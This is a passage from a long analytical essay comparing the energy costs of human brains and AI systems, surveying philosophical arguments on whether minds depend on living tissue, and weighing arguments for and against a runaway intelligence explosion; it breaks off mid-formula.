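The energy used to train GPT-3 would have fed about 74 people to the age of 20, and the energy used to train Grok 4 about 17,700. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Sam Altman Is Dangerously Brain-Dead*, a hostile reply, counts only the brain's energy use, at 12 watts. That gives 2.1 megawatt-hours per person, or 0.16 per cent of GPT-3's training energy. By that measure, training a person takes hundreds of times less energy than training GPT-3, so Altman's comparison weakens his own argument.

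But a company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for, while a person's education serves one career. If 100 million people use a model that took 1,287 megawatt-hours to train, each user's share is about 13 watt-hours, less than a brain uses in an hour. This is the best argument on Altman's side, though each user's share depends on how many people use the model before a newer one replaces it, and the figure excludes the energy used in earlier experiments and failed runs.

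Planet Earth and Beyond also objects that the comparison assumes equal ability. It cites a test in which the best AI system completed only 2.5 per cent of a set of real freelance jobs. That test used systems from 2025, and later ones are considerably more capable, but energy figures for two workers still mean little if only one of them can do the job.

Its other objection is moral. People do not raise children in order to obtain answers to questions, and a child's food is not a production cost that someone could save by building a data centre instead. This also affects the arithmetic, because the 17.5 megawatt-hours keep a person alive, and that person would eat the same amount without learning anything. Models also learn from what people have written. If a future engineer's food counts as training energy, some of the food eaten by the people whose writing a model is trained on should count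 towards the model's training energy.

### Energy and cost per completed task

Altman also said that a fairer comparison would be between the energy an already trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses to answer the same one. He thought AI had probably caught up already on that basis. He is likely to be right about short questions. If someone takes five minutes to write a paragraph that a model produces using 0.3 watt-hours, the person's body uses about 8 watt-hours, including about 1.7 for the brain.

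Longer tasks are less clear because models often fail at them. Take a job that a person does in an hour for $50. Suppose that an AI agent takes 560 watt-hours and $10 in fees per attempt and succeeds half the time, and that a person needs 15 minutes to check each attempt. On average, one success takes two attempts and half an hour of checking:

energy: 2 × 560 + 50 for the checker's body = 1,170 watt-hours

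cost: 2 × $10 + $25 for the checker's time = $45

The agent is then slightly cheaper than the person but uses almost 12 times as much energy as the person's body does in an hour. If it succeeded in nine attempts out of ten, the cost would fall to $25 and the energy to 650 watt-hours. If it succeeded in one attempt out of four, it would cost $90, and hiring the person would be cheaper. Reliability affects the cost comparison more than the price of electricity does, because 1,170 watt-hours cost about 12 cents.

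The choice of unit determines which side does better. The table uses the same assumptions, with a 50 per cent success rate. Its second-to-last row divides humanity's total energy use of 2 × 10^13 watts by eight billion people, which gives 2,500 watts each for homes, transport, industry and everything else.

| What one counts | Person | Machine | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power while working | 20 W for the brain | 1,000 W for one B200 chip | Person |
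| Energy to train | 17.5 MWh | 1,287 MWh for GPT-3 | Person |
| Training energy per user, with 100 million users | 17.5 MWh | 13 Wh | Machine |
| Short answer | 8 Wh | 0.3 Wh | Machine |
| One-hour task, extra energy for mental effort only | 1 Wh | About 1,120 Wh | Person |
| One-hour task, whole body | 100 Wh | 1,170 Wh | Person |
| One-hour task, share of the world's energy use | 2,500 Wh | About 2,370 Wh | Machine, narrowly |
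| One-hour task, cost | $50 | $45 | Machine |

Each row suits a different purpose. The first can help engineers design better chips because it concerns how the hardware works. Power grid planners need the machine's total energy use, without subtracting what a person would have used, because people still eat and heat their homes when a machine takes over their work. Employers will look mainly at the last row.

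The commentator Warwick Powell instead measured energy use in brain-hours. He calculated that a 50-megawatt data centre uses as much energy as 2.5 million brains, to support his view that AI solves mathematical problems by brute force rather than intelligence. But such a data centre would use 2.5 million brain-hours in an hour whether it answered 2.5 million people's questions or failed to solve a single problem.

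## 2022 to 2026: Whether the brain's abilities depend on living tissue

Comparing a brain's energy use with a chip's makes sense only if both can do the same work. Many philosophers and computer scientists have assumed this is possible because they think of the mind as something like software that can run on any suitable machine. Others now argue that the brain's abilities depend on the chemistry of living cells, and that no digital computer could feasibly reproduce them. If they are right, even Stiefel and Coggan's figures for simulating a brain are too low, because the simulation they started from left out much of that chemistry.

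### Thinking as software

The older view owes much to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that some philosophers held that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. Putnam replied in 1967 that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain. If pain were a single kind of brain state, these animals would have to share some physical and chemical state that occurs exactly when an animal is in pain. Putnam thought it far more likely that different bodies produce pain in different ways. This reasoning led many philosophers to functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of.

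Engineers can build a mousetrap in many ways, but every design has to hold a mouse. Computation seems to depend even less on its material. Morse code needs only a difference between short and long signals, so a lamp, a whistle or marks on paper will do. The philosopher John Haugeland called such systems medium independent. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) describes a common view that any computations the brain performs must be medium independent, unlike digestion.

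A thought experiment makes the view attractive. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals, so you carry on as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. The philosopher David Chalmers has used this story to argue that people could upload their minds to computers.

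### Thagard's argument from energy

In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2021) objects that the older view ignores energy. He argues that every real system that processes information needs energy, and that its energy needs depend on its material. He concludes that information processing also depends on the system's material, so substrate independence, another name for medium independence, fails in important cases.

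Thagard says one thing depends on another when changing the second causes important changes in the first. He admits that A may depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. A letter costs more to send by air than by sea, but it is the same letter. Similarly, a different material could change how much energy a computation uses without changing its result. Thagard's premises do support the weaker conclusion that whether a computation is practical to run depends on the material. An argument against thinking machines would also need the premise that running the computation in silicon takes more energy than anyone can supply.

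Thagard argues persuasively that the mathematics of computation proves little about real machines. It shows that any computer can in principle carry out any computation that another can, but only by assuming an imaginary machine with unlimited time and memory and no need for energy. He remarks that a neural network built out of toilet paper would be too slow, fragile and energy-hungry to be useful. He also doubts the surgeon's story, because silicon chips would not fit among the neurons, match their timing or run on glucose. These are good reasons to doubt the operation, though a machine outside the skull would avoid most of these difficulties.

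The only whole-brain estimate Thagard cites is that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would draw half a gigawatt on the computers of the time. That is 25 million times the brain's 20 watts, but only about three-fifths of the capacity of the Abilene data centre, so the estimate does not supply the missing premise. Thagard says only that nobody can take for granted that human thought will convert into computer programs, and does not conclude that artificial intelligence is impossible.

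### Fuel that is also a signal

The figure of half a gigawatt may be far too low if a network of simplified neurons leaves out something essential. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) argues that it does. Neuroscientists have found that the brain's work involves much more than all-or-nothing electrical spikes, and because evolution reused whatever was already in the cell, the chemistry that feeds neurons is entangled with the chemistry that carries information.

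ATP, the molecule that fuels the ion pumps, is her clearest example. *Is the mind a program?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, quotes her account of its other roles. Glial cells called astrocytes pass waves of calcium to one another by releasing ATP, and these waves affect how neurons fire. Outside the cell, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less active and seems to be the main reason people get sleepy. Inside the cell, some of it turns into a messenger molecule that can change a neuron's response in less than a second. A model that treats ATP only as fuel leaves out these signals.

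This makes the surgeon's task much harder. A replacement chip has to detect adenosine and many other substances, release the right ones, and change over time as a living neuron does. Cao suspects that only something very like a neuron could do all this. Simulating the chemistry in full detail instead looks hopeless to her, because simulating just two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing.

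Commenters on *Is the mind a program?* reasonably objected that showing a molecule affects neurons does not show that it does important computing. Fluctuations in ATP might be noise that a simulation could safely omit. Or a molecule's effect might be simple enough to capture in a few extra lines of code, for example as a single number for how tired a brain region is. One commenter proposed accepting a simulation that differed from the original person no more than severe lack of sleep would change that person. The author replied that with so many candidate mechanisms, at least one probably matters. He also wanted the program to reproduce one brain's exact conscious experience, which is a stricter requirement than matching human abilities.

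### Chirimuuta's two conditions

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, tried to move the dispute from what is possible in principle to what is feasible. She calls a system's abilities practically medium independent if some formal description of the system meets two conditions. People must be able to feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon in place of living cells, and it must account for everything the system is known to do. "Feasibly" means with resources that people might reasonably have, which excludes speculative technology. If no description meets both conditions, the abilities are practically medium dependent.

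An office computer passes both tests. Engineers could in principle build one from other components, and a description of its logic covers everything it does. But nobody could build a version of Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century mechanical computers large and fast enough to run Microsoft Word, so a computer that can be built from one material can't necessarily be built from every other.

According to Chirimuuta, the brain fails because no single description of it meets both conditions. Artificial neural networks run well on chips, but they imitate only some of the brain's electrical signalling and reproduce only some of its abilities. They learn much more slowly than animals do, which she links to the chemistry they leave out. A description that included every relevant molecule might account for all the abilities, but no computer could run it. It is still an open question whether some description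 in between would be detailed enough to account for the abilities and simple enough for a computer to run. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about this, and she cites a very simplified model of part of the visual cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

### Analogue and digital costs

She expects no such description for reasons of efficiency. She asks the reader to imagine signalling with a forearm. A digital code uses two positions, up and down, so it sends one bit. An analogue code uses the angle of the arm, and an observer who can tell 16 angles apart receives four bits. The analogue code relies on how an arm moves, so it is harder to transfer to a candle or a flag.

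She takes the principle from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who compared the costs of analogue and digital circuits in *Analog versus Digital* (1998). Analogue circuits let the physics of a component do the arithmetic, so they need fewer parts and less energy for rough work. Their weakness is noise. Each extra bit of precision means telling apart twice as many levels, and where random thermal noise sets the limit, this takes about four times the power. A digital adder needs only one more stage for each extra bit. Suppose that at 4 bits the analogue circuit uses 1 unit of power and the digital one 100. Then the costs are

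8 bits: analogue 4^4 = 256, digital 200

12 bits: analogue 4^8 = 65,536, digital 300

Analogue computing is therefore more efficient than digital when low precision is enough, but far less efficient when high precision is needed. Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient design mixes the two and spreads information over many wires of moderate precision, and he suggested that the brain works this way.

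His comparison helps explain why brains need so little power, but it doesn't show that the savings require living cells. It also applies to silicon circuits, and many AI programs can use numbers of 8 bits or fewer, a precision at which analogue hardware might compete. Chirimuuta agrees that analogue machines can be practically medium independent. One such machine calculates with a metal disc, and a rigid plastic disc would work just as well.

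### What evolution could afford

Chirimuuta then turns from analogue machines to living ones. Because large brains need a lot of food, evolution favoured brains that got as much signalling as possible out of their materials. If a material detail makes no difference to what the brain can do, the brain is not using it to carry information, and she argues that evolution would have eliminated such waste. She concludes that nearly all the details matter and that no simplified description will capture them.

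An earlier version of the argument, *The case against medium independence* (Chirimuuta, 2024), compares two ways of sending messages with a flock of sheep. A farmer can put up electric fences so that the sheep stand only in positions that a code allows. The fences cost money, but the code would work equally well with goats. Or the farmer can let the sheep wander and slowly learn what their movements reveal about the terrain, the weather and their hunger. This method costs less and conveys more, but it would fail if goats replaced the sheep. A digital computer is like the fenced flock because it uses energy to keep heat and other disturbances from changing a 0 into a 1.

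However, the brain also keeps some physical details from affecting its signals. Thinner axons would use less energy, but if they were much thinner than the smallest real ones, a single ion channel that opened by accident could set off a false spike. The brain therefore spends extra energy on thicker axons to prevent such errors. Spikes are also all-or-nothing signals, somewhat like bits. Chirimuuta allows for the control of noise, but she may underestimate how much control a brain needs. For example, some memories last a lifetime, so the brain must preserve them even though most of the proteins in a synapse last only days or weeks.

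She made a similar point in 2018, in a passage that Cao quotes. She wrote that living systems keep working in the same way through constant disturbances, and that the patterns that matter can stay the same while the details change, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape. For the brain to be medium-independent in practice, there would have to be a description of those patterns. Experiments will have to determine whether one exists. Evolution's tendency to avoid waste makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

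### Two senses of one term

Zoe Drayson and Gualtiero Piccinini, who both defend the medium independence of computation, argue that critics have misunderstood the claim. Drayson accepts that the properties of nerve tissue affect how a brain processes information. But she defines computing as implementing a formal system, such as a set of rules for turning some symbols into others, and those rules can be stated without referring to any material. By this definition, computation in nerve tissue is as medium independent as computation in electronics.

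Piccinini and his co-author Neal Anderson add that every actual computer depends on its medium, which determines how fast it runs, how hot it gets and how much energy it uses, but that machines made of different materials can perform the same computation. They cite artificial image-recognition networks, which engineers developed after discoveries about the visual cortex of cats, as evidence that at least some of the brain's computations can be performed outside living tissue. Evolution may have produced a very efficient way of doing something in cells, but they think this does not show that only cells can do it.

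Part of the disagreement is about words. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, points out that "medium independent" can apply either to a purely mathematical object or to a description of a physical thing that leaves out some of the details. A mathematical object is medium independent by definition, but a neuroscientist's model of a brain region is the second kind, and the details it leaves out may matter. Chirimuuta argues that philosophers have confused the two senses. Brains, unlike computers, were not designed to follow formal rules. She adds that even if the brain does implement a formal system, this is of little use if running that system elsewhere would take a data centre the size of Asia.

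She is right that the practical question remains after Drayson's reply, but Piccinini and Anderson's last point also applies to her practical claim. The brain uses little energy because it exploits its material. This shows that copying its method in another material would take more energy, but not how much more or whether anyone could supply it.

### How much chemistry a data centre could run

A data centre can draw tens of millions of times as much power as a brain, so a method that uses far too much energy for an ape may still be feasible for a company. Chirimuuta calls for others to estimate how much computing it would take to simulate the chemical signals in a neural circuit. Such estimates would show whether the obstacle is today's electricity supply or something closer to a law of nature.

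A rough calculation shows how much depends on the level of detail. Suppose that a simulation has to track 100 chemicals at each of the brain's 10^15 synapses, updating each amount 1,000 times a second with 10 operations. On chips that do 10^12 operations per joule, it needs

100 × 1,000 × 10 = 10^6 FLOP/s per synapse

10^6 FLOP/s × 10^15 synapses = 10^21 FLOP/s

10^21 FLOP/s ÷ 10^12 FLOP per joule = 10^9 W, or 1 gigawatt

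That is about the capacity of today's largest data centre. With 10^14 synapses, the lower end of Carlsmith's range, the estimate falls to 100 megawatts. The true figure could be a hundred times higher, because real simulations run far below a chip's best efficiency. The LineShine run reached about 1 per cent.

Simulating the same chemistry atom by atom is another matter. Programs that do this typically advance in steps of about 2 × 10^-15 seconds. With 100,000 atoms, enough for a pair of proteins and the water around them, and 1,000 operations per atom at each step, keeping up with real time takes

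10^5 × 10^3 ÷ (2 × 10^-15 s) = 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s

or 50 gigawatts for a single pair of proteins. Cao and Chirimuuta are therefore right that nobody will simulate a brain in that way on digital chips. But concentrations of chemicals might be enough, and then the cost would be large without being absurd. Neither calculation supplies the knowledge of which 100 chemicals to track or how they interact, which may be the greater difficulty.

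### Human-like intelligence and other kinds

All these figures are for copying a brain. Chirimuuta's second condition requires such a copy, since the description must account for everything a brain can do. She concludes in her fourth section that human-like artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. She uses the term for a machine that has all human abilities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating whatever procedures the brain uses. She sees building with living or lifelike material as the only feasible route, but thinks nobody can solve the technical problems at present.

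She concedes that her argument does not rule out that artificial networks may develop, or may already have, "an alien form of information processing" that people could reasonably call intelligence. This concession matters more for the singularity than her conclusion does, because an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described needs only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and, as Sandberg pointed out, a machine can do a task by quite different means from a brain. Cao makes a similar concession. Her doubts concern the brain's abilities as a whole. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter there, and she cites artificial networks that recognise objects and sounds as relative successes.

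A third account of living computation leaves even more room for capable machines. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru summarise their paper on how brains differ from digital computers. Brains combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and each shapes the other. Brains also have no clear boundary between program and hardware, because processes from single ion channels to the whole brain affect one another. The need to save energy determines how brains learn and what they can represent. Milinkovic and Aru argue that changing a brain's material changes its computation, whereas a programmer can ignore a computer's transistors.

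They do not claim that only living things can have minds. A new kind of machine might compute in the same way with other materials, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a review of theories of consciousness, also reads their theory as depending on the style of organisation. Their argument is about consciousness, and they write that digital systems can still become more capable. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they have not shown that these three features are part of what consciousness is, rather than incidental to how animals produce it. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes the more general point that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function.

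### What the extra energy buys

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, accepts much of the case for the efficiency of brains but draws a very different lesson from it. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) describes an analogue chip in which voltages represent the activity of neurons and conductances represent the strengths of connections. The current through each connection equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add together. A digital chip has to switch many transistors for every multiplication to get the same sum.

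The drawback of analogue chips is that no two are quite alike. A network trained to use the quirks of one chip will not work properly on another, so what it has learned is lost when the chip fails. Hinton calls this mortal computation. He suggested that it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion connections on a few watts. He also noted that the usual training method needs an exact model of the calculation, which such a chip can't provide, so engineers would need a different method.

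In talks from 2023 onwards, he stressed what digital machines get in return for their higher energy use. Because every copy of a digital model behaves identically, thousands of copies can study different material at once and then average the changes to their connections, and each copy then benefits from what all of them have studied. People have to pass on knowledge by talking, writing and showing. A model with the 70 billion parameters of Chinchilla, at 16 bits each, holds

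7 × 10^10 × 16 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 bits

If a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits, passing on that much would take about 11 billion sentences, or roughly 1,800 years of talking at one sentence every five seconds. A fast network link can copy the model in minutes. The comparison exaggerates the difference because many of those bits are redundant, but even a thousandth as many would take nearly two years to say.

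Chirimuuta regards the separation of program from hardware as waste. It would be waste for an animal, which never has to run its brain's program on another animal's neurons, but it lets a company copy a model from one machine to another. Hinton came to think that digital computing may be the better form of intelligence if energy is cheap. Energy efficiency is therefore a poor way to predict which design will win, though being easy to copy does not make a model capable.

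### Two arguments that do not rest on energy

If living tissue were essential for some other reason, cheap electricity would not help. The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman gave such a reason in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They begin with affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a creature with goals finds in its surroundings. Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver, which can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody can list all its possible uses, because they depend on what else is around and what somebody needs, and no procedure can deduce the next use from the earlier ones.

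Roli and colleagues argue that a computer program works within a set of possibilities that its designers fixed in advance. It can search those possibilities very quickly, but it can't add to them. Organisms can, because they build and maintain themselves. This gives them goals of their own, which make some things in their surroundings matter to them. Roli and colleagues conclude that no algorithm will achieve general intelligence in this sense, however much computing power it has.

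The main reply is that a program does not need a list of uses to find a new one. Nobody typed the uses of a screwdriver into a language model, yet a model can suggest many, including some for situations its developers never considered. Its basic symbols are fixed, but so are the letters of the alphabet, and people describe new inventions with those. Roli and colleagues could answer that the model's knowledge comes from people who discovered such uses in the course of living. That is a fair point, but it does not show that a model cannot find new combinations. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is only weak evidence that programs can find new uses, because each game allows a small, fixed set of moves. The argument about goals is harder to answer if the aim is to create an independent agent. It matters less for an intelligence explosion, since a machine could improve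 other machines in pursuit of a goal that people gave it.

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues took a mathematical approach in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagined an engineer with every advantage, including perfect data about what people do in any situation and any learning method that could be invented. The engineer has to produce a program that behaves as a person might, and it need only do so noticeably more often than chance. The researchers set out to prove that this task is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows explosively as the situations become more complex. An efficient method for it could also solve a large family of problems that nearly all computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. If the proof applied to real AI, extra data centres would make almost no difference.

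Van Rooij and colleagues argued that finding a human-like program by learning from examples is intractable. They did not claim this of thinking itself, since brains manage it. Michael Guerzhoy argued in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024) that their proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof allows almost any link between situations and behaviour, including patterns built to defeat a learner, but real human behaviour is highly structured. Learning systems also have built-in tendencies to try some kinds of solution first, and these may suit that structure.

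Problems that are intractable in general often have manageable cases. No known method quickly finds the shortest tour through every possible set of cities, but programs have found it for sets of tens of thousands. Language models already predict what people write far better than chance. A model that gives the right token a probability of only 7 per cent does 3,500 times better than a blind guess among 50,000 tokens. This doesn't refute the theorem, because predicting a word is much less than behaving like a person, and the theorem is about how the difficulty grows. But showing that human behaviour is one of the hard cases would first require a definition of "human-like" precise enough for a proof, and Guerzhoy considers the lack of one a main barrier to repairing the argument.

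## 2010 to 2026: Whether self-improvement would run away

Good believed that a machine better than people at designing machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers examined this claim in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He divided the argument into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the argument fails.

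### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not depend on Vinge's or Kurzweil's dates. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Each premise also assumes no "defeaters", which are anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

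He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Cao's and Chirimuuta's arguments count against such a simulation, at least on digital computers. They weaken the argument from evolution less, because Chalmers did not require the machine to be a digital computer.

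How soon smarter-than-human AI follows human-level AI depends on how people build the first human-level system. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot improve the method enough to produce geniuses. Copying a brain has a similar drawback, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. In 2010, Chalmers expected machine learning to be easier to extend, and the scaling laws published ten years later support him, at least for predicting text.

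The step from AI+ to AI++ needs what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer (1.1^49 ≈ 107). But suppose that the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5, and keep halving. Then

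1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

and the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expected returns to hold up. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The example is weak support for the thesis, because Turing worked on problems that other mathematicians had prepared, and one large success does not show that the same proportion would hold 49 times in a row.

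Chalmers's argument, like Good's, does not need a single scale of intelligence. But if programming ability exploded while scientific or social abilities did not, the explosion would be much less interesting. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle and thought it an open question how closely such abilities are correlated.

### Faster machines and cleverer machines

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter agreed with most of this. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, concentrated on the difference between more speed and more intelligence. The argument he found most compelling is about speed. If computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and machines then take over, the next doubling also needs two years of research. But the machines now think twice as fast, so they finish in one year, and the doubling after that takes six months:

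2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the speed would be infinite. Hutter expected the laws of physics to prevent that, but he thought computers could still get extremely fast before reaching a physical limit.

Vinge's example of the dog suggests that speed alone need not make anything more intelligent. Hutter imagined a society of software minds running on computers that keep getting faster. If everything in it sped up equally, its members would notice no change, but people outside would soon be unable to follow what was happening. The argument also assumes that only research takes time, when a faster designer would still have to wait for a factory to make the new chips.

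Hutter also described a less dramatic outcome. The economist Robin Hanson had estimated that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Intelligent machines might cause another jump, to a doubling every month or week. That would transform the world, but no quantity would become infinite, and growth would not have to keep accelerating afterwards.

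### Whether minds get harder to understand

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article in *Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued, like Pinker, that fast hardware is not enough. They thought nobody could write the necessary software without first understanding human cognition in depth. They expected diminishing returns from that research because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to get any further. Allen and Greaves did not call a singularity impossible, but they doubted that it would arrive by 2045.

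Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design can't be as complicated as they feared. The human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information once repetition is removed, and parts of the brain repeat the same small circuit an enormous number of times. He also cited evidence that software improves quickly. Between 1988 and 2003, the time needed to solve one standard planning problem fell by a factor of about 43 million. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

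The size of the genome limits the length of the recipe for a brain, but a short recipe can be very hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people have studied the game for more than two thousand years without exhausting it. Much of an adult brain's organisation also comes from experience. Kurzweil's planning problem is a good example of fast progress in software, but on a task that mathematicians could define exactly.

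Developers have since produced language models without understanding human cognition, so the complexity brake did not stop them. It could still slow self-improvement if better models require a theory of why current ones work. It may matter less if trial and error is enough, because machines can do a great deal of it.

### A growth equation

A simple equation shows what is at stake in the argument about returns. Let I be a system's ability to do AI research, and suppose that the rate at which it improves depends on its present level:

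dI/dt = c × I^r

The left side is the speed of improvement, c sets the initial pace, and r measures the returns to intelligence. Doubling ability doubles the speed of improvement if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1. All three cases in the table start at I = 1 with c = 0.5 a year, so they begin at the same pace.

| Returns | Level after 4 years | Years from 1 to 2 | Years from 2 to 4 | Years from 4 to 8 |
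|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| r = 1 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| r = 1.5 | Infinite | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Only the last row shows an intelligence explosion, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. No real system can become infinitely capable, so the equation would have to fail before the fourth year. The three systems would be hard to tell apart during the first year, ending it at levels of about 1.6, 1.6 and 1.8. A short record of progress is therefore poor evidence about which row describes the world.

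Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the same three cases in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call AI progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it speeds up without any increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. They report that r has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors when the number of researchers stays the same. AI adds a second feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models that help find better algorithms. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the strength of this loop plus the original r has to exceed 1.

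The value of r also depends on how one measures I. The same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chalmers acknowledged this problem for his own argument.

### Problems that grow faster than ability

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that r is too low for an explosion because designing minds gets harder much faster than minds improve. His example was computational chemistry, where even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times as much work for a problem twice the size. If designing intelligence is like that, he wrote, a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a machine only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a critical reply by Gwern Branwen, quotes his reasoning at length.

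That figure appears to be a mistake. Suppose that a team at level 1 can build a machine at level 2, and that the work needed grows with the square of the level. A machine at level 2 can do twice as much work as the team, so it can reach a level √2, or about 1.4, times higher than the team did. That gives 2.8, which is above its own level. The following generations reach

2 × √2 ≈ 2.83

2 × √2.83 ≈ 3.36

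2 × √3.36 ≈ 3.67

and the levels approach 4 without passing it. Naam's conclusion that there would be no runaway is right on these assumptions, but the machines do keep getting better for a while.

The ceiling appears only because every generation starts from scratch and works for the same length of time. If each machine can instead build on earlier designs, each small increase in level takes work proportional to the current level, but the machine's working speed is proportional to that level too. The level therefore rises by the same amount every year, with no ceiling and no explosion, and r in the growth equation is 0. If the machines' success also pays for more chips, so that the work they do grows with the square of their level, r rises to 1.

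Branwen objects that a slightly imperfect answer to a hard problem is often good enough and much easier to find. By 2007, for example, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. Branwen also points out that two agents can face the same kind of difficulty yet differ enormously in speed, and that Naam's calculation holds computing resources fixed. A small advantage may also have large effects, as when a slightly better chess player wins most of the games.

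These replies refute the claim that complexity theory makes an explosion impossible, but they don't show that r exceeds 1. If the computation a problem needs grows with the square of its size, a thousand times as much computing power lets a machine solve a problem only about 32 times larger, and somebody has to supply that power. Nobody knows whether there are good shortcuts for designing minds.

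### Whether ideas run out

The philosopher David Thorstad combined several such doubts in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that a claim of long, accelerating growth needs very strong evidence and that its defenders have not provided it. Good ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits may stop chips from improving. He also noted that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting.

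Chip-making is the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling every two years as it had in the early 1970s. This is clear evidence of diminishing returns, but it does not by itself rule out an explosion. An 18-fold increase over 43 years is about 7 per cent a year, while density grew by about 35 per cent a year, both measured as continuous rates:

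35 ÷ 7 = 5

Chip density grew five times as fast as the research effort behind it. If better chips had supplied researchers in proportion to their density, research effort would have grown fast enough to overcome the diminishing returns. Training new engineers takes much longer than copying a program. Thorstad's evidence is therefore stronger against an intelligence explosion driven by human researchers than against one in which the technology itself does the research.

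His point about slow steps is harder to rebut. More machine researchers help only with the work they can do, and AI research also needs chips.

### Chips, experiments and electricity

Imagine a project that takes a researcher ten weeks: six for thinking and programming, and four for running experiments on chips. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes

6 ÷ 10 + 4 = 4.6 weeks

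or a little less than half the original time. Even with instant thinking it would take four weeks, so the work could never go more than 2.5 times as fast. Engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic ran into it when Claude began producing so much code that human review became the slowest step.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A machine could perhaps get by with fewer chips by choosing better experiments or testing ideas on smaller models, but an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who later worked on the paper with Cunningham, tried to measure how far AI companies can replace computing power with labour.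 Labour was a good substitute in one version of their model but a very poor one in another, which allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. They could not tell from the data which version was right.

Training compute may be a separate limit. As Gundlach and colleagues found, most of the transformer's advantage appears only in large models. An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper illustrates an extreme form of this with the rule

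capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

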